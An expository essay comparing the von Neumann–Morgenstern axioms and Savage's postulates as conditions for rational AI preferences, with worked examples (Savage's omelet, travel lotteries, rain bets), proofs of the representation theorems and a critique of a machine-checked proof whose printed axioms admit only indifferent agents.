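# Savage's axioms or the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms: requirements for rational AI preferences and what each costs

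## Preferences, gambles and representation theorems

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it cannot be sure how its choices will turn out. The agent is usually a person, but economists apply the same theory to households and firms, and it applies equally to an AI system that picks between actions. Under expected utility theory, the field's standard doctrine, the agent should give every possible outcome a number, weight each number by the probability of that outcome, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total.

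Decision theorists use axioms to explain why anyone should follow this rule and where the numbers come from. Each axiom is a condition on an agent's preferences, for instance that they should not run in a circle. An agent whose preferences meet a suitable list of axioms behaves as if it maximised the expected value of a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes. The two best-known lists are the VNM axioms, which the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944, and the seven postulates, P1 to P7, in the statistician Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972; first edition 1954). The lists overlap a good deal, but they differ over the source of probabilities and over P7, which turns out to limit how high or low utility can go. If an AI is meant to act on human preferences, the choice of list determines which of those preferences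 it can keep and which somebody has to alter.

### Acts and lotteries

Both sets of axioms start from a preference relation, which compares options two at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses A ≼ B to mean that the agent finds B at least as good as A. If A ≼ B holds and B ≼ A does not, the agent strictly prefers B to A. If both hold, it is indifferent between them.

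There is still no agreement on what a preference is. Many economists hold that preferring an option is simply being disposed to choose it, while most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice. Savage was nearer to the economists, and wanted to determine a person's preferences from their decisions between acts rather than from introspection. His approach suits machines because an observer can record what a system chooses without first deciding whether it makes judgements.

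Savage's example is a cook making an omelet. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and the cook must either use or waste a sixth, which may be rotten.

| Act | The egg is good | The egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelet | No omelet, five good eggs destroyed |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelet, one good egg destroyed | Five-egg omelet |

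The columns are states, which are ways the world might be that the cook cannot control. The cells are outcomes, which are complete descriptions of how things turn out as far as she cares. Savage called them "consequences" and let them include health, the well-being of other people and the will of God. Each row is an act, a rule that assigns an outcome to every state. If the cook does not know whether one rotten egg would spoil the bowl, Savage splits the states further to cover that doubt. An act can also be a whole plan, such as breaking the egg into the bowl and having toast if the omelet is ruined.

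The table doesn't give the probability that the egg is rotten. The cook forms her own opinion about that, and Savage's theory recovers it from her choices. Now suppose the farm has tested the batch and printed on the box that one egg in ten is rotten, and the cook accepts this figure. Breaking the egg into the bowl then becomes a lottery, a list of outcomes with given probabilities, with a 0.9 probability of a six-egg omelet and a 0.1 probability of no omelet. A lottery leaves out the states that produce each outcome. An act that ruins the omelet if the egg is rotten differs from one that ruins it if somebody draws the one black ball from an urn of ten, but both yield the same lottery. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's agent ranks lotteries, while Savage's ranks acts.

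Here, "gamble" covers both. The omelet gambles are finite, with two possible outcomes each, but a gamble can also be infinite. The classic example is the St. Petersburg gamble, which pays $1 with probability 1/2, $2 with probability 1/4, $4 with probability 1/8 and so on without end. Each possible prize adds fifty cents to the expected payment, which is therefore infinite.

### From preferences to numbers

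If there are finitely many options, and the agent can compare any two of them without ever going in a circle, it is easy to number them so that better options get higher numbers. These numbers show only the order of the options, so their averages can't reliably rank gambles. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one gamble gives an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another gives an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5. Renumbering the best outcome from 5 to 10 keeps all four outcomes in the same order but raises the second average to 5, which reverses the comparison between the gambles.

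Preferences between gambles can fix the spacing between utilities. We assign 1 to the six-egg omelet and 0 to the ruined breakfast. We then offer the cook a choice between a certain five-egg omelet with a saucer to wash and a lottery that gives the six-egg omelet with probability p and the ruined breakfast otherwise, and vary p until she is indifferent. If that happens at p = 0.75, the five-egg omelet with a saucer has a utility of 0.75. Suppose the same procedure gives the six-egg omelet with a saucer a utility of 0.95. If one egg in ten is rotten, breaking the egg into the bowl has an expected utility of 0.9 and breaking it into the saucer has 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.93, so she should use the saucer. If fewer than one egg in sixteen is rotten, she should use the bowl.

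This calculation assumes that the cook ranks lotteries by their expected utility in the first place, and it is fair to ask why she should. A representation theorem removes the assumption. It is a proof that if preferences obey certain axioms, then there is a utility function u such that, for any gambles A and B that the theorem covers,

A ≼ B if and only if EU(A) ≤ EU(B),

where EU(A) is the sum, over the possible outcomes of A, of each outcome's probability times its utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem takes the probabilities as given and delivers u. Savage's delivers both u and the probabilities.

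The utility function describes preferences the agent already has. As far as the theorem goes, the saucer has more utility because the cook prefers it. Philosophers disagree about whether there is more to utility than this. Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, separates the view that preferences define utility from the view that they only help us discover it, and notes that even those who hold the first view disagree about whether the number stands for anything psychologically real, such as strength of desire.

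The theorems do not settle that dispute. They do not show that the agent calculates anything, that it has a concept of utility, or that the derived numbers match its internal states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* concedes that an agent could satisfy Savage's axioms while its actual beliefs and desires were quite different from the ones the theorem assigns, and that some other formula might fit the same preferences and better match its psychology. It replies that real beliefs and desires are still the best explanation of why the expected utility formula fits. That inference is reasonable for people, because we know a great deal about them besides their choices, but it is weaker for an unfamiliar machine.

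The instruction to maximise expected utility is ambiguous. Buchak points out that it can mean "given your utility function, maximise its expectation" or "be such that there is some utility function whose expectation you maximise". Only the second is equivalent to obeying the axioms. If preferences define utility, an agent that breaks the axioms has no utility function, so telling it to maximise one does not help.

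### Utility is not welfare

"Utility" also has an older sense, which causes confusion. When Daniel Bernoulli wrote about gambling in 1738, he had in mind the satisfaction that money brings. Buchak recounts that he proposed that this satisfaction grows with the logarithm of a person's wealth, by the same formula for everybody. Moral philosophers still use "utility" for happiness or well-being, which utilitarians add up across people.

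A utility function in this sense represents only an agent's preferences, whatever the reasons for them. If the cook would rather give the omelet to a hungry neighbour than eat it, the outcome in which the neighbour eats gets the higher number, even if the cook enjoys her morning less. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so multiplying all her utilities by 4 and adding 1 gives numbers that describe the same preferences. Utilities therefore cannot be compared between people without a further assumption. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two travellers can rank three holidays identically and accept exactly the same lotteries between them, although the holidays range from living hell to a dream come true for one and from bad to quite bad for the other.

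The distinction matters most when utility is bounded, meaning that all its values lie between two fixed numbers. Bounded utility limits which risks the agent will take. It does not imply that happiness has a ceiling, or that the millionth happy life is less happy than the first. Suppose an agent's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and its present situation has a utility of 0.9. It will turn down any gamble with more than a one-in-ten chance of dropping it to 0, whatever the prize. Someone who thinks a large enough prize would justify the risk is objecting to how bounded utility treats gambles, even if the prize consists of welfare.

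### Norms and assumptions of plenty

Some axioms express a norm of reason, so an agent who breaks them seems to have made a mistake. Others only assume that there are enough options for the proof to work. The philosopher Patrick Suppes (1956), in *The Role of Subjective Probability and Utility in Decision-Making*, called these rationality axioms and structure axioms. His example is a bread distributor who must order 700, 800 or 900 loaves in the evening without knowing whether it will rain the next day, which gives him three options and two states. An axiom that requires infinitely many options is false here, but Suppes was reluctant to call the distributor irrational for having too few options.

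Suppes's *The Measurement of Belief* (1974) proposes two tests for identifying which axioms are requirements of rationality. Such an axiom should still hold when some of the states are deleted. It should also follow from the existence of the numerical representation, since an axiom that does not follow assumes something extra. Two of Savage's postulates fail: P5, which excludes an agent who is indifferent between everything, and P6, which in effect requires events of arbitrarily small probability. Suppes counts the other five, including P7, as rationality axioms. P7 bounds utility, so on his classification that bound has to be defended or rejected as a norm.

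These tests identify structure axioms more reliably than they identify requirements of rationality. The requirement that an agent be able to compare any two options passes them because any two numbers can be compared, but many philosophers deny that a rational agent must have a view about every pair. None of the VNM axioms is a structure axiom, but the theorem still assumes a rich supply of options, because it needs a set of lotteries that contains every probability mixture of its members.

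Savage's P6 assumes a plentiful supply of events with small probabilities, and he defended it by arguing that a coin the agent believes to be fair will provide them if tossed often enough. Suppes answered that a patient deciding whether to have major surgery gets no help from thinking about coin tosses. That seems right about patients, but it has less force against the designer of an AI, who can give the machine a random number generator without changing anybody's preferences about surgery. The designer must then supply preferences over all the new gambles that combine surgery with coin tosses, most of which no human being has ever considered. Adopting a norm is more demanding than adopting an assumption like P6, because where human preferences violate the norm, some of them have to change.

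### Why AI researchers care

One reason these axioms matter is the prediction that, as AI systems become more capable, they will come to have utility functions, even if nobody designs them to. The argument starts from the losses an agent faces if it breaks the axioms. Suppose it prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, and will pay a little for each improvement. A trader can then swap its A for B, B for C and C for A, leaving it with what it started with and less money. Training, competition or the system's own efforts to correct itself might remove such preferences. The prediction is contested, but if it is even roughly right, the axioms that capable systems converge on will shape the goals they can have, including whether those goals are bounded.

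The other reason is the plan to give AI a utility function that represents human values. An AI that serves people needs to rank the options it will meet, including ones its designers never thought of, and a utility function is a compact way to do so. Only preferences that obey the axioms have such a function, and human preferences often violate them. Savage knew this and used his postulates "to police my own decisions for consistency". He reported that when he found his preferences were circular, he had no difficulty reversing one. Unlike Savage, someone who makes human values consistent for an AI is revising other people's preferences.

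### Three sets of axioms to compare

The theorems grew out of two separate lines of work. In the 1920s, Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy independently proposed that we can infer a person's probability for an event from the bets she will accept. As Formenti (2026) describes the obstacle in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, a bet reveals beliefs and tastes at once, and both men dealt with this by making assumptions about utility. In the 1940s, von Neumann and Morgenstern instead took probabilities as given and derived utility. *On rereading Savage* (Pawitan and Lee, 2021) presents Savage's book as uniting the two approaches, with one set of axioms on preferences that yields both probability and utility. Ramsey had sketched a different route to much the same result almost thirty years earlier, but he never gave a full proof, and Savage's version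 became the standard one.

Since probabilities can be derived without P7, we could require an AI to satisfy any of three sets of axioms. The VNM axioms apply to lotteries, whose probabilities must be given in advance, and in their usual form they guarantee expected utility only for finite gambles. P1 to P6 apply to acts and derive the probabilities from the agent's own preferences, but they also guarantee expected utility only for finite gambles. P1 to P7 extend the guarantee to infinite gambles, but they imply that utility is bounded.

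## The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

Four conditions on how an agent ranks lotteries guarantee a utility function, and the proof is short enough to give in full. The mixture pA + (1 − p)B gives lottery A with probability p and lottery B otherwise, and A ~ B means the agent is indifferent between them. A certain outcome counts as a lottery with one prize.

### The four axioms

| Axiom | Condition, for all lotteries A, B and C |
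|---|---|
| Completeness | A ≼ B or B ≼ A, or both |
| Transitivity | If A ≼ B and B ≼ C, then A ≼ C |
| Continuity | If A ≼ B ≼ C, then B ~ pC + (1 − p)A for some probability p |
| Independence | For every p above 0 and up to 1, A ≼ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≼ pB + (1 − p)C |

Completeness means the agent can compare any two lotteries, and transitivity means its comparisons never run in a circle. An agent that satisfies both axioms ranks all lotteries from worst to best, with ties allowed.

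Continuity rules out an outcome so bad that even a tiny chance of it outweighs any ordinary gain. Many people think they would never risk their lives for $10, however small the risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, even though crossing carries a very small chance of death.

Independence is the most disputed of the four axioms. In the argument for it, the mixture is resolved in two stages. A first draw decides whether the agent gets C or moves on to the second stage, where it gets whichever of A or B it chose beforehand. The choice matters only if the draw doesn't produce C, and the agent then gets A or B, so its preference between those two should determine which mixture it prefers.

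The independence axiom needs the words "if and only if". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives only one direction, that A ≼ B implies the same ranking of the mixtures, and this allows preferences that no expected utility function can represent. Suppose a cook thinks any chance of an omelet, however small, is as good as a certain omelet, and that no chance at all is worse. She satisfies the one-way version and the other three axioms, but expected utility would have to rise with the probability of an omelet. The other direction rules her out. She is indifferent between a certain omelet and a coin toss that gives an omelet on heads and nothing on tails. We can describe the certain omelet as a coin toss that gives an omelet on either side, so the two options differ only on tails. Independence would then require her to be indifferent between an omelet and nothing, but she prefers the omelet.

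The notation also contains a fifth assumption, that only the overall probabilities matter. A 0.5 chance of getting a ticket that has a 0.2 chance of winning is treated as the same lottery as a 0.1 chance of winning. The agent therefore cannot enjoy suspense or dislike drawn-out gambles, unless the description of the outcomes includes the suspense.

These axioms differ slightly from the ones von Neumann and Morgenstern published in 1944. HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory* traces a close variant of them to N. E. Jensen in 1967. The original list did not mention independence, and its absence caused great confusion, as Fishburn and Wakker (1995) recount in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*. Jacob Marschak and John Nash first published the condition in 1950. Two years later, Edmond Malinvaud showed that von Neumann and Morgenstern had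 assumed it without noticing. They had treated all equally good options as a single object, which makes sense only if swapping one for another inside a mixture leaves the mixture equally good.

### Building the utility function

Suppose there are finitely many outcomes. By completeness and transitivity, some outcome b is at least as good as all the others, and some outcome w is at least as bad as all the others. If the agent is indifferent between b and w, independence makes it indifferent between all lotteries, and any constant utility function represents its preferences. Otherwise b is strictly better than w, and the proof uses them as the ends of a measuring scale. Let S(p) be the lottery that gives b with probability p and w with probability 1 − p.

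We first show that higher points on the scale are better, meaning that S(p) is better than S(q) whenever p is greater than q. S(p) differs from w only in giving b instead of w with probability p. Since b is better than w, S(p) is better than w by independence. S(q) is a mixture that gives S(p) with probability q/p and w otherwise. Replacing the w in this mixture with S(p) gives S(p) for certain. Since S(p) is better than w, this replacement is an improvement by independence, so S(p) is better than S(q).

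Next we place each outcome on the scale. Any outcome x lies between w and b, so by continuity there is a probability p at which x ~ S(p). Only one p works, because S(p) gets strictly better as p rises. We call this probability the utility of x and write it u(x). So u(b) = 1 and u(w) = 0.

The third step deals with lotteries. Suppose lottery L gives outcomes x₁, x₂, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ. Take out x₁ and put S(u(x₁)) in its place. The agent is indifferent between the two, and the rest of the lottery stays the same, so by independence it is indifferent to the swap. Do the same for x₂ and so on to the end of the list. Transitivity links the swaps together, so the agent is indifferent between L and the lottery we finish with, whose only prizes are b and w. The total probability of b in that lottery is

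p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ),

which is the expected utility of L. So L ~ S(EU(L)).

The same is true of any other lottery M. To compare L with M, the agent can compare S(EU(L)) with S(EU(M)), and by the first step, the one with the higher number is better. Therefore L ≼ M if and only if EU(L) ≤ EU(M), which is what we wanted to prove.

Conversely, if an agent maximises the expected value of some utility function, its preferences satisfy all four axioms. Independence holds because the expected utility of pA + (1 − p)C is p·EU(A) + (1 − p)·EU(C), so the C terms cancel in a comparison with pB + (1 − p)C. An agent that violates any axiom is therefore not maximising the expected value of any utility function, at least over these outcomes.

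An agent's preferences can still have structure if they violate one of the axioms. In *The hyperreals and the von Neumann–Morgenstern representation theorem*, Pruss (2024) describes what remains if we drop continuity and keep the other three. Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that, when there are finitely many outcomes, we can give each one a list of numbers. The agent then compares expected values by the first entry, turning to the second only to break ties, and so on. An AI that first minimised the probability of a fatal accident, and considered cost only between equally safe options, would have preferences of this kind.

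### An example with three outcomes

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. She is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Cardiff is the best outcome, b, with utility 1, and Amsterdam is the worst, w, with utility 0, so Bangkok has utility 0.75.

Now suppose that she must choose between two prize draws with these probabilities:

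| | Amsterdam | Bangkok | Cardiff | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draw | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.675 |
| Second draw | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.6375 |

The axioms require her to prefer the first draw, even though the second has twice the chance of her favourite city. She finds Bangkok exactly as good as a certain lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, so that lottery can replace Bangkok in each draw. The first draw's 0.50 chance of Bangkok becomes an extra 0.375 chance of Cardiff and an extra 0.125 chance of Amsterdam, for totals of 0.675 and 0.325. The same replacement gives the second draw totals of 0.6375 and 0.3625. Both draws are now between the same two cities, and the first gives her a higher chance of Cardiff, which she prefers.

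She had never had to consider these draws before. One judgement about Bangkok, together with her ranking of the cities, fixed her preference between every pair of lotteries over the three. This makes the theorem attractive to someone designing an AI, but a mistake about Bangkok would spread to all of those choices.

### Scale and zero point

We could have given Amsterdam and Cardiff any two numbers, so long as Cardiff's was higher. Suppose that the expected value of another function v also ranks lotteries as the agent does. Since x is exactly as good as S(u(x)), v must give them the same value:

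v(x) = u(x)·v(b) + (1 − u(x))·v(w) = v(w) + [v(b) − v(w)]·u(x).

So v is u multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. Once we choose the zero and the unit, all the other utilities are fixed. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way, since they differ only in their zero and the size of a degree.

Any other kind of change can misrepresent her preferences between gambles, even if it keeps the outcomes in the same order. Every permitted change preserves the ratios between differences in utility. For this traveller, the difference in utility between Bangkok and Cardiff is a third of the difference between Amsterdam and Bangkok, and that ratio reflects which risks she will take.

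### Unlimited outcomes, finite lotteries

If there are infinitely many outcomes, there may be no best or worst one to mark the end of the scale. The proof on the HET Website instead uses any two lotteries r and s, with s the better, and assigns them utilities of 0 and 1. It then measures anything outside this range by mixing it with r or s. If a 1% chance of some wonderful outcome, with r otherwise, is exactly as good as s, that outcome has a utility of 100. If a 1% chance of some terrible outcome, with s otherwise, is exactly as good as r, that outcome has a utility of −99.

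The axioms allow a VNM agent's utility function to be unbounded, since for every outcome there could be another with twice the utility. But each lottery must have finitely many prizes. *VNM Theorem*, by abramdemski, defines a gamble as either an outcome or a probability distribution over a finite set of gambles. The third step of the proof relies on this because it replaces one prize at a time and would never finish if there were infinitely many. The theorem therefore does not cover the St. Petersburg gamble, and extending it to infinite lotteries takes further assumptions.

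### Checking the proof by machine

*From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) proves the theorem in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The proof covers only finite, non-empty sets of outcomes. Li splits the independence axiom into one condition for strict preference and another for indifference, proves that together they are equivalent to the usual "if and only if" version, and treats the case of an agent that is indifferent between everything separately.

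Parsert and Kaliszyk had already published such a proof in another system, Isabelle, in *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (2018). In the version dated 2026, they point out a lemma that they say the literature never mentions. Their version of independence covers replacing the first part of a mixture, and they had to prove separately that replacing the second part works too. They also mark where the proof has to select one best outcome from several that may be tied.

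Most of this is minor, but some small details change which preferences the axioms allow. The HET Website allows the p in independence to be 0. Both mixtures are then C, so the axiom would make every agent indifferent between everything. Li avoids that slip, but the continuity axiom printed in Li's paper has a similar fault. It applies whenever A ≼ B ≼ C and C is strictly better than A, and requires some mixture of A and C to be strictly better than B. If B is C, some mixture of A and C must be better than C, which independence forbids. Only an agent that is indifferent between all lotteries can therefore satisfy the printed axioms. Requiring B to be strictly between A and C, as Jensen's version does, fixes this. Parsert and Kaliszyk's continuity axiom requires a mixture exactly as good as B, so it does not have the problem.

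The computer check correctly showed that the theorem follows from those axioms, but it did not test whether any interesting agent could satisfy them. Li then defines an "aligned" AI as one that meets these axioms and some further conditions, including one about catastrophic outcomes. As printed, the definition admits only an AI that is indifferent between a catastrophe and anything else.

### Where the probabilities come from

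The theorem takes the probabilities in each lottery as given. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* interprets von Neumann and Morgenstern's probabilities as objective chances, like those of a roulette wheel, but notes that the formalism of expected utility doesn't require any one interpretation. Most decisions don't come with known chances. A mountaineer deciding whether to try for a summit may have good weather records, but she still has to judge how well they apply to today. An AI that uses the VNM axioms in such cases needs some other reason to hold beliefs that behave like probabilities.

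One reason comes from Dutch book arguments, which go back to Ramsey and de Finetti. In these arguments, an agent will buy or sell tickets that pay $1 if some event happens, each at a price matching its confidence in the event. If it prices "rain" at 60 cents and "no rain" at 50 cents, a bookmaker can sell it both tickets for $1.10. Exactly one will pay, so the agent loses ten cents whatever the weather. If the prices add up to less than a dollar, the bookmaker buys both tickets instead. The agent can avoid a guaranteed loss on every finite set of such bets only if its prices obey the laws of probability.

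The argument assumes that the agent has a single price at which it will take either side of a bet, and that it values a bundle of bets at the sum of their separate prices. The second assumption is reasonable if each extra dollar is worth the same to the agent, which is already a claim about its utility function. We could state the bets in utility instead of dollars, but the VNM method needs probabilities to measure utility. An agent can avoid this circularity if it accepts the chances of some device, such as a fair coin, and uses them to measure its utilities before betting on anything else.

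The other well-known justification, which the physicist Richard Cox published in 1946, does not involve bets. Cox assumed that an agent assigns a number to the plausibility of each proposition, and the same number to logically equivalent propositions. He also assumed that the plausibility of "not A" depends only on that of A, and that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on the plausibility of B and the plausibility of A given B. Since we can build up "A and B and C" in two orders, the rule for combining plausibilities must give the same answer both ways. Under suitable smoothness conditions, every such rule becomes multiplication once the plausibilities are suitably rescaled, and the rescaled plausibilities obey the laws of probability.

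Cox's theorem assumes that a single number can express how plausible a proposition is. Someone who thinks evidence can leave two propositions incomparable will reject this assumption. The theorem also needs many propositions. In 1999 the computer scientist Joseph Halpern constructed a counterexample with finitely many propositions, and repaired versions of the theorem assume there are enough to fill in the scale of plausibility.

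Neither argument determines which probabilities the agent should have or shows that probabilities are all that should matter when it chooses. Suppose an AI assigns a probability of 0.5 to a fair coin landing heads and, after very little research, 0.5 to a new company surviving the year. A $100 bet on heads and a $100 bet on the company are the same lottery, so a VNM agent must be indifferent between them. None of the four axioms states this requirement, which comes from applying them to lotteries.

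## Savage's first six axioms

Savage's theorem derives both beliefs and utilities from a ranking of acts. His own statements of the postulates are long because some involve four acts at once. The shorter versions below are close to those in *Savage for dummies and experts* (Abdellaoui and Wakker, 2020).

An event is a set of states, such as all the states in which it rains tomorrow. In the table, f, g, h and k are acts, x and y are outcomes, and E and F are events. The act fEh gives whatever f gives if E happens, and whatever h gives if it doesn't. An outcome written alone stands for the act that gives it in every state, so xEy gives x if E happens and y otherwise. This makes xEy a bet on E when x is the better outcome. f ≺ g means the agent strictly prefers g to f. E is null if fEh ~ gEh for all f, g and h, meaning that what an act gives in E never affects a choice.

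| Axiom | Condition |
|---|---|
| P1 | ≼ is complete and transitive |
| P2 | fEh ≼ gEh if and only if fEk ≼ gEk |
| P3 | If E is not null, x ≼ y if and only if xEh ≼ yEh |
| P4 | If y ≺ x and y′ ≺ x′, then xEy ≼ xFy if and only if x′Ey′ ≼ x′Fy′ |
| P5 | y ≺ x for some outcomes x and y |
| P6 | If f ≺ g, then for any outcome x we can split the states into finitely many events E₁, …, Eₙ such that xEᵢf ≺ g and f ≺ xEᵢg for every i |

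### P1 and P2

P1 applies the first two VNM axioms to acts. A woman planning tomorrow's outing must be able to rank the lake, the park and the museum, and her ranking can't be circular. Savage considered letting some pairs of acts be incomparable, which would fit the feeling of being undecided, but guessed that the theory would then lose much of its power and gain little realism.

A full ranking is also hard to observe. In Savage's example, a hot man prefers a swim to a shower and a shower to a glass of beer. Once he has chosen the swim, offering him the other two won't reveal how he ranks them, because he already has the swim. To get around this, W. Allen Wallis suggested to Savage that the man rank all three and then receive whichever of two randomly drawn options he ranked higher.

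P2 is the sure-thing principle. Here are four bets on tomorrow's weather, adapted from a horse race in Pawitan and Lee:

| Bet | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Cloud | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Rain or sun | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Cloud or sun | $0 | $100 | $100 |

The bets on rain and on cloud both pay nothing if it is sunny. The other two bets differ from them only in paying $100 in that case. Since both bets in each pair pay the same if it is sunny, P2 requires anyone who prefers "rain" to "cloud" to prefer "rain or sun" to "cloud or sun". The best-known violation of P2, Ellsberg's urn, has this structure.

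P2 lets us define preference given an event. The agent prefers g to f given E if it prefers gEh to fEh, two acts that differ only in E. Without P2, this preference could depend on which h we used for the states outside E.

Savage motivated the principle with a businessman who is thinking of buying some property before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he decides to buy. Pawitan and Lee object that the businessman compares two acts while P2 concerns four, and they think the story illustrates dominance instead. But in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, Baccelli and Hartmann (2023) prove that, for preferences that satisfy P1, P2 is equivalent to a version of the businessman's reasoning: if we split the states into finitely many events, and act g is at least as good as act f given each of them, then g is at least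 as good as f.

An event is usually null because the agent is sure it won't happen, but it can also be null because the agent doesn't care what happens if it does. Pawitan and Lee mention a person who has no preference about what becomes of his wealth after his death. If he is also indifferent to everything else his choices might affect after he dies, the theorem assigns his death a probability of zero, even if he feels seriously ill.

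### P3 to P6

P3 requires the ranking of outcomes to be the same in every event that is not null. Savage tests this on a person who can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket before a picnic. She prefers the bathing suit, but would reverse her preference if she learned that the picnic wouldn't be near water. This breaks P3 if owning the suit and owning the racket are the outcomes. Savage replied that they are really acts, and that the outcomes are things like a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a shadeless beach with a new racket while the friends swim. Baccelli and Hartmann show that P3, like P2, is equivalent to a form of dominance, which for P3 compares the outcomes themselves in each event. Neither P2 nor P3 implies the other. For example, the picnicker can satisfy P2 but violate P3 if owning the suit and owning the racket are treated as outcomes.

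P4 requires the choice of which event to bet on not to depend on the size of the prize. Savage imagines a man about to open two eggs, one brown and one white. We offer him a dollar if the egg he names turns out to be good, and promise to replace both eggs with good ones whatever happens. If he names the brown egg for a dollar, he should still name it for a penny. Without the promise, he would have a stake in the eggs themselves as well as in the bet.

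P5 excludes an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. A single preference, such as preferring a dollar to nothing, is enough to satisfy it.

P6 requires that changing an act on a sufficiently unlikely event never reverses a strict preference. Suppose the woman planning her outing prefers $100 if it rains to $100 if it snows. Now suppose the rain bet also makes her lose her house if a coin produces one particular sequence of heads and tails. If the sequence is long enough, P6 requires that she still prefer the rain bet. It must be possible to divide the states into parts so small that she would keep this preference whichever part led to the loss.

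### From bets to an ordering of events

The first step of the theorem uses bets to define likelihood. Event E is no more likely than F if the agent does not prefer a bet on E to a bet on F with the same prizes. P4 ensures that this comparison comes out the same for every pair of prizes in which the agent prefers one to the other, and P5 ensures that at least one such pair exists.

In *Notes on Savages Foundations of Statistics*, Mayo-Wilson (2014) proves in detail that the resulting relation is what Savage called a qualitative probability. This means that it has three properties:

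- It is complete and transitive, which follows from P1 with the help of P4 and P5.
- If G overlaps neither E nor F, then E is no likelier than F if and only if "E or G" is no likelier than "F or G". This comes from P2, because two bets that both win in G can be changed to lose there without affecting which is preferred.
- No event is less likely than an impossible one, and an event that is certain to happen is strictly likelier than an impossible one. P3 gives the first half of this and P5 the second.

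We now have an order, but still no numbers. De Finetti had asked whether every qualitative probability on finitely many states agrees with some numerical probability, and Savage listed the question as open in 1954. As *Dividing a cake for the irrationally entitled* (2025) recounts, Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg showed in 1959 that some do not. To see how this can happen, suppose an agent cares only about winning a bet on a race between five horses, a, b, c, d and e, and makes these judgements about which horse will win:

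- "b or c" is less likely than "a"
- "a or b" is less likely than "c or d"
- "a or c" is less likely than "b or e"
- "d or e" is less likely than "a, b or c"

An agent can hold all four and satisfy P1 to P5, but no probabilities fit them. Each probability on the left would have to be smaller than the one on the right, yet the two sides add up to the same total, because each side counts a, b and c twice and d and e once.

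P6 rules this out. Applied to bets, it implies that if E is less likely than F, we can split the states into finitely many events so small that adding any one of them to E still leaves it less likely than F. Long sequences of coin flips can serve as the small events, and Savage points out that the coin need not be fair, as long as each sequence is unlikely enough. If the agent in the example must also compare the horses with sets of coin flips while obeying all the axioms, it must give up at least one of its four judgements.

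Savage derives numerical probabilities by counting small events. He splits the states into n events of nearly equal likelihood, meaning that no r of them together are more likely than any r + 1. To measure an event E, he finds the largest number k such that some k of them together are no more likely than E. The probability of E is the limit of k/n as n grows. *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2015) describes the same idea in terms of covering an event. If that takes at least m of the n pieces, the event's probability should be close to m/n.

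### Measuring the chance of rain

Suppose the woman planning her outing thinks a certain coin is fair. She will flip it five times, and she is indifferent between bets on any two of the 32 possible sequences. These sequences are equally likely and exactly one must happen, so each has a probability of 1/32. We list them and offer her a choice between $100 if it rains tomorrow and $100 if the coin produces one of the first k sequences. After each answer, we change k to halve the remaining range.

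| Sequences that win | Their probability | Her choice | What follows for rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.5 | Coin | Below 0.5 |
| 8 | 0.25 | Rain | Above 0.25 |
| 12 | 0.375 | Coin | Below 0.375 |
| 10 | 0.3125 | Coin | Below 0.3125 |
| 9 | 0.28125 | Rain | Above 0.28125 |

Her probability of rain is therefore between 0.281 and 0.313. If we call it 0.297, we are wrong by less than 0.016. Each additional flip and choice halves the margin. After ten flips and ten choices, we might find that she prefers rain to 307 of the 1,024 sequences but prefers 308 of them to rain, which puts her probability between 0.2998 and 0.3008.

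We never asked her how likely she thought rain was, but the procedure relies on the axioms at every step. P4 lets us use $100 rather than some other prize. P1 requires her to have an answer every time, although few people have opinions about the weather that are precise to a tenth of a percentage point. The states must also describe the weather and the coin together, because otherwise no act could bet on both.

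### From probabilities to utility

Once he has numerical probabilities, Savage turns acts into lotteries and reuses von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof. He first has to show that preferences between acts depend only on the probabilities of their outcomes. Suppose events E and F are equally likely and do not overlap, and an act gives x in E and y in F. The agent is indifferent to swapping x and y, because bets on E and F are equally good and, by P2, the outcomes in the other states don't matter if the swap leaves them unchanged. If two acts give the same finite list of outcomes with the same probabilities, we can turn one into the other by dividing events and making such swaps, so the agent is indifferent between them.

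Next we derive VNM independence. To build the mixtures pA + (1 − p)C and pB + (1 − p)C as acts, we choose an event D of probability p, spread the outcomes of A or B over D in the proportions each lottery specifies, and put C outside D. By P2, the agent's preference between the two acts then depends only on how it ranks A and B given D. We must still show that this ranking matches its ranking of A and B outright.

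If p = 1/4, we split the states into four equally likely events, one of which is D, and place a small copy of A and a small copy of B in each. The agent must compare A with B the same way on all four, since only probabilities matter. If it prefers B on one, it prefers B on all four, and by the businessman's reasoning it prefers B overall. The same argument works for any fraction, and P6 extends it to the remaining probabilities.

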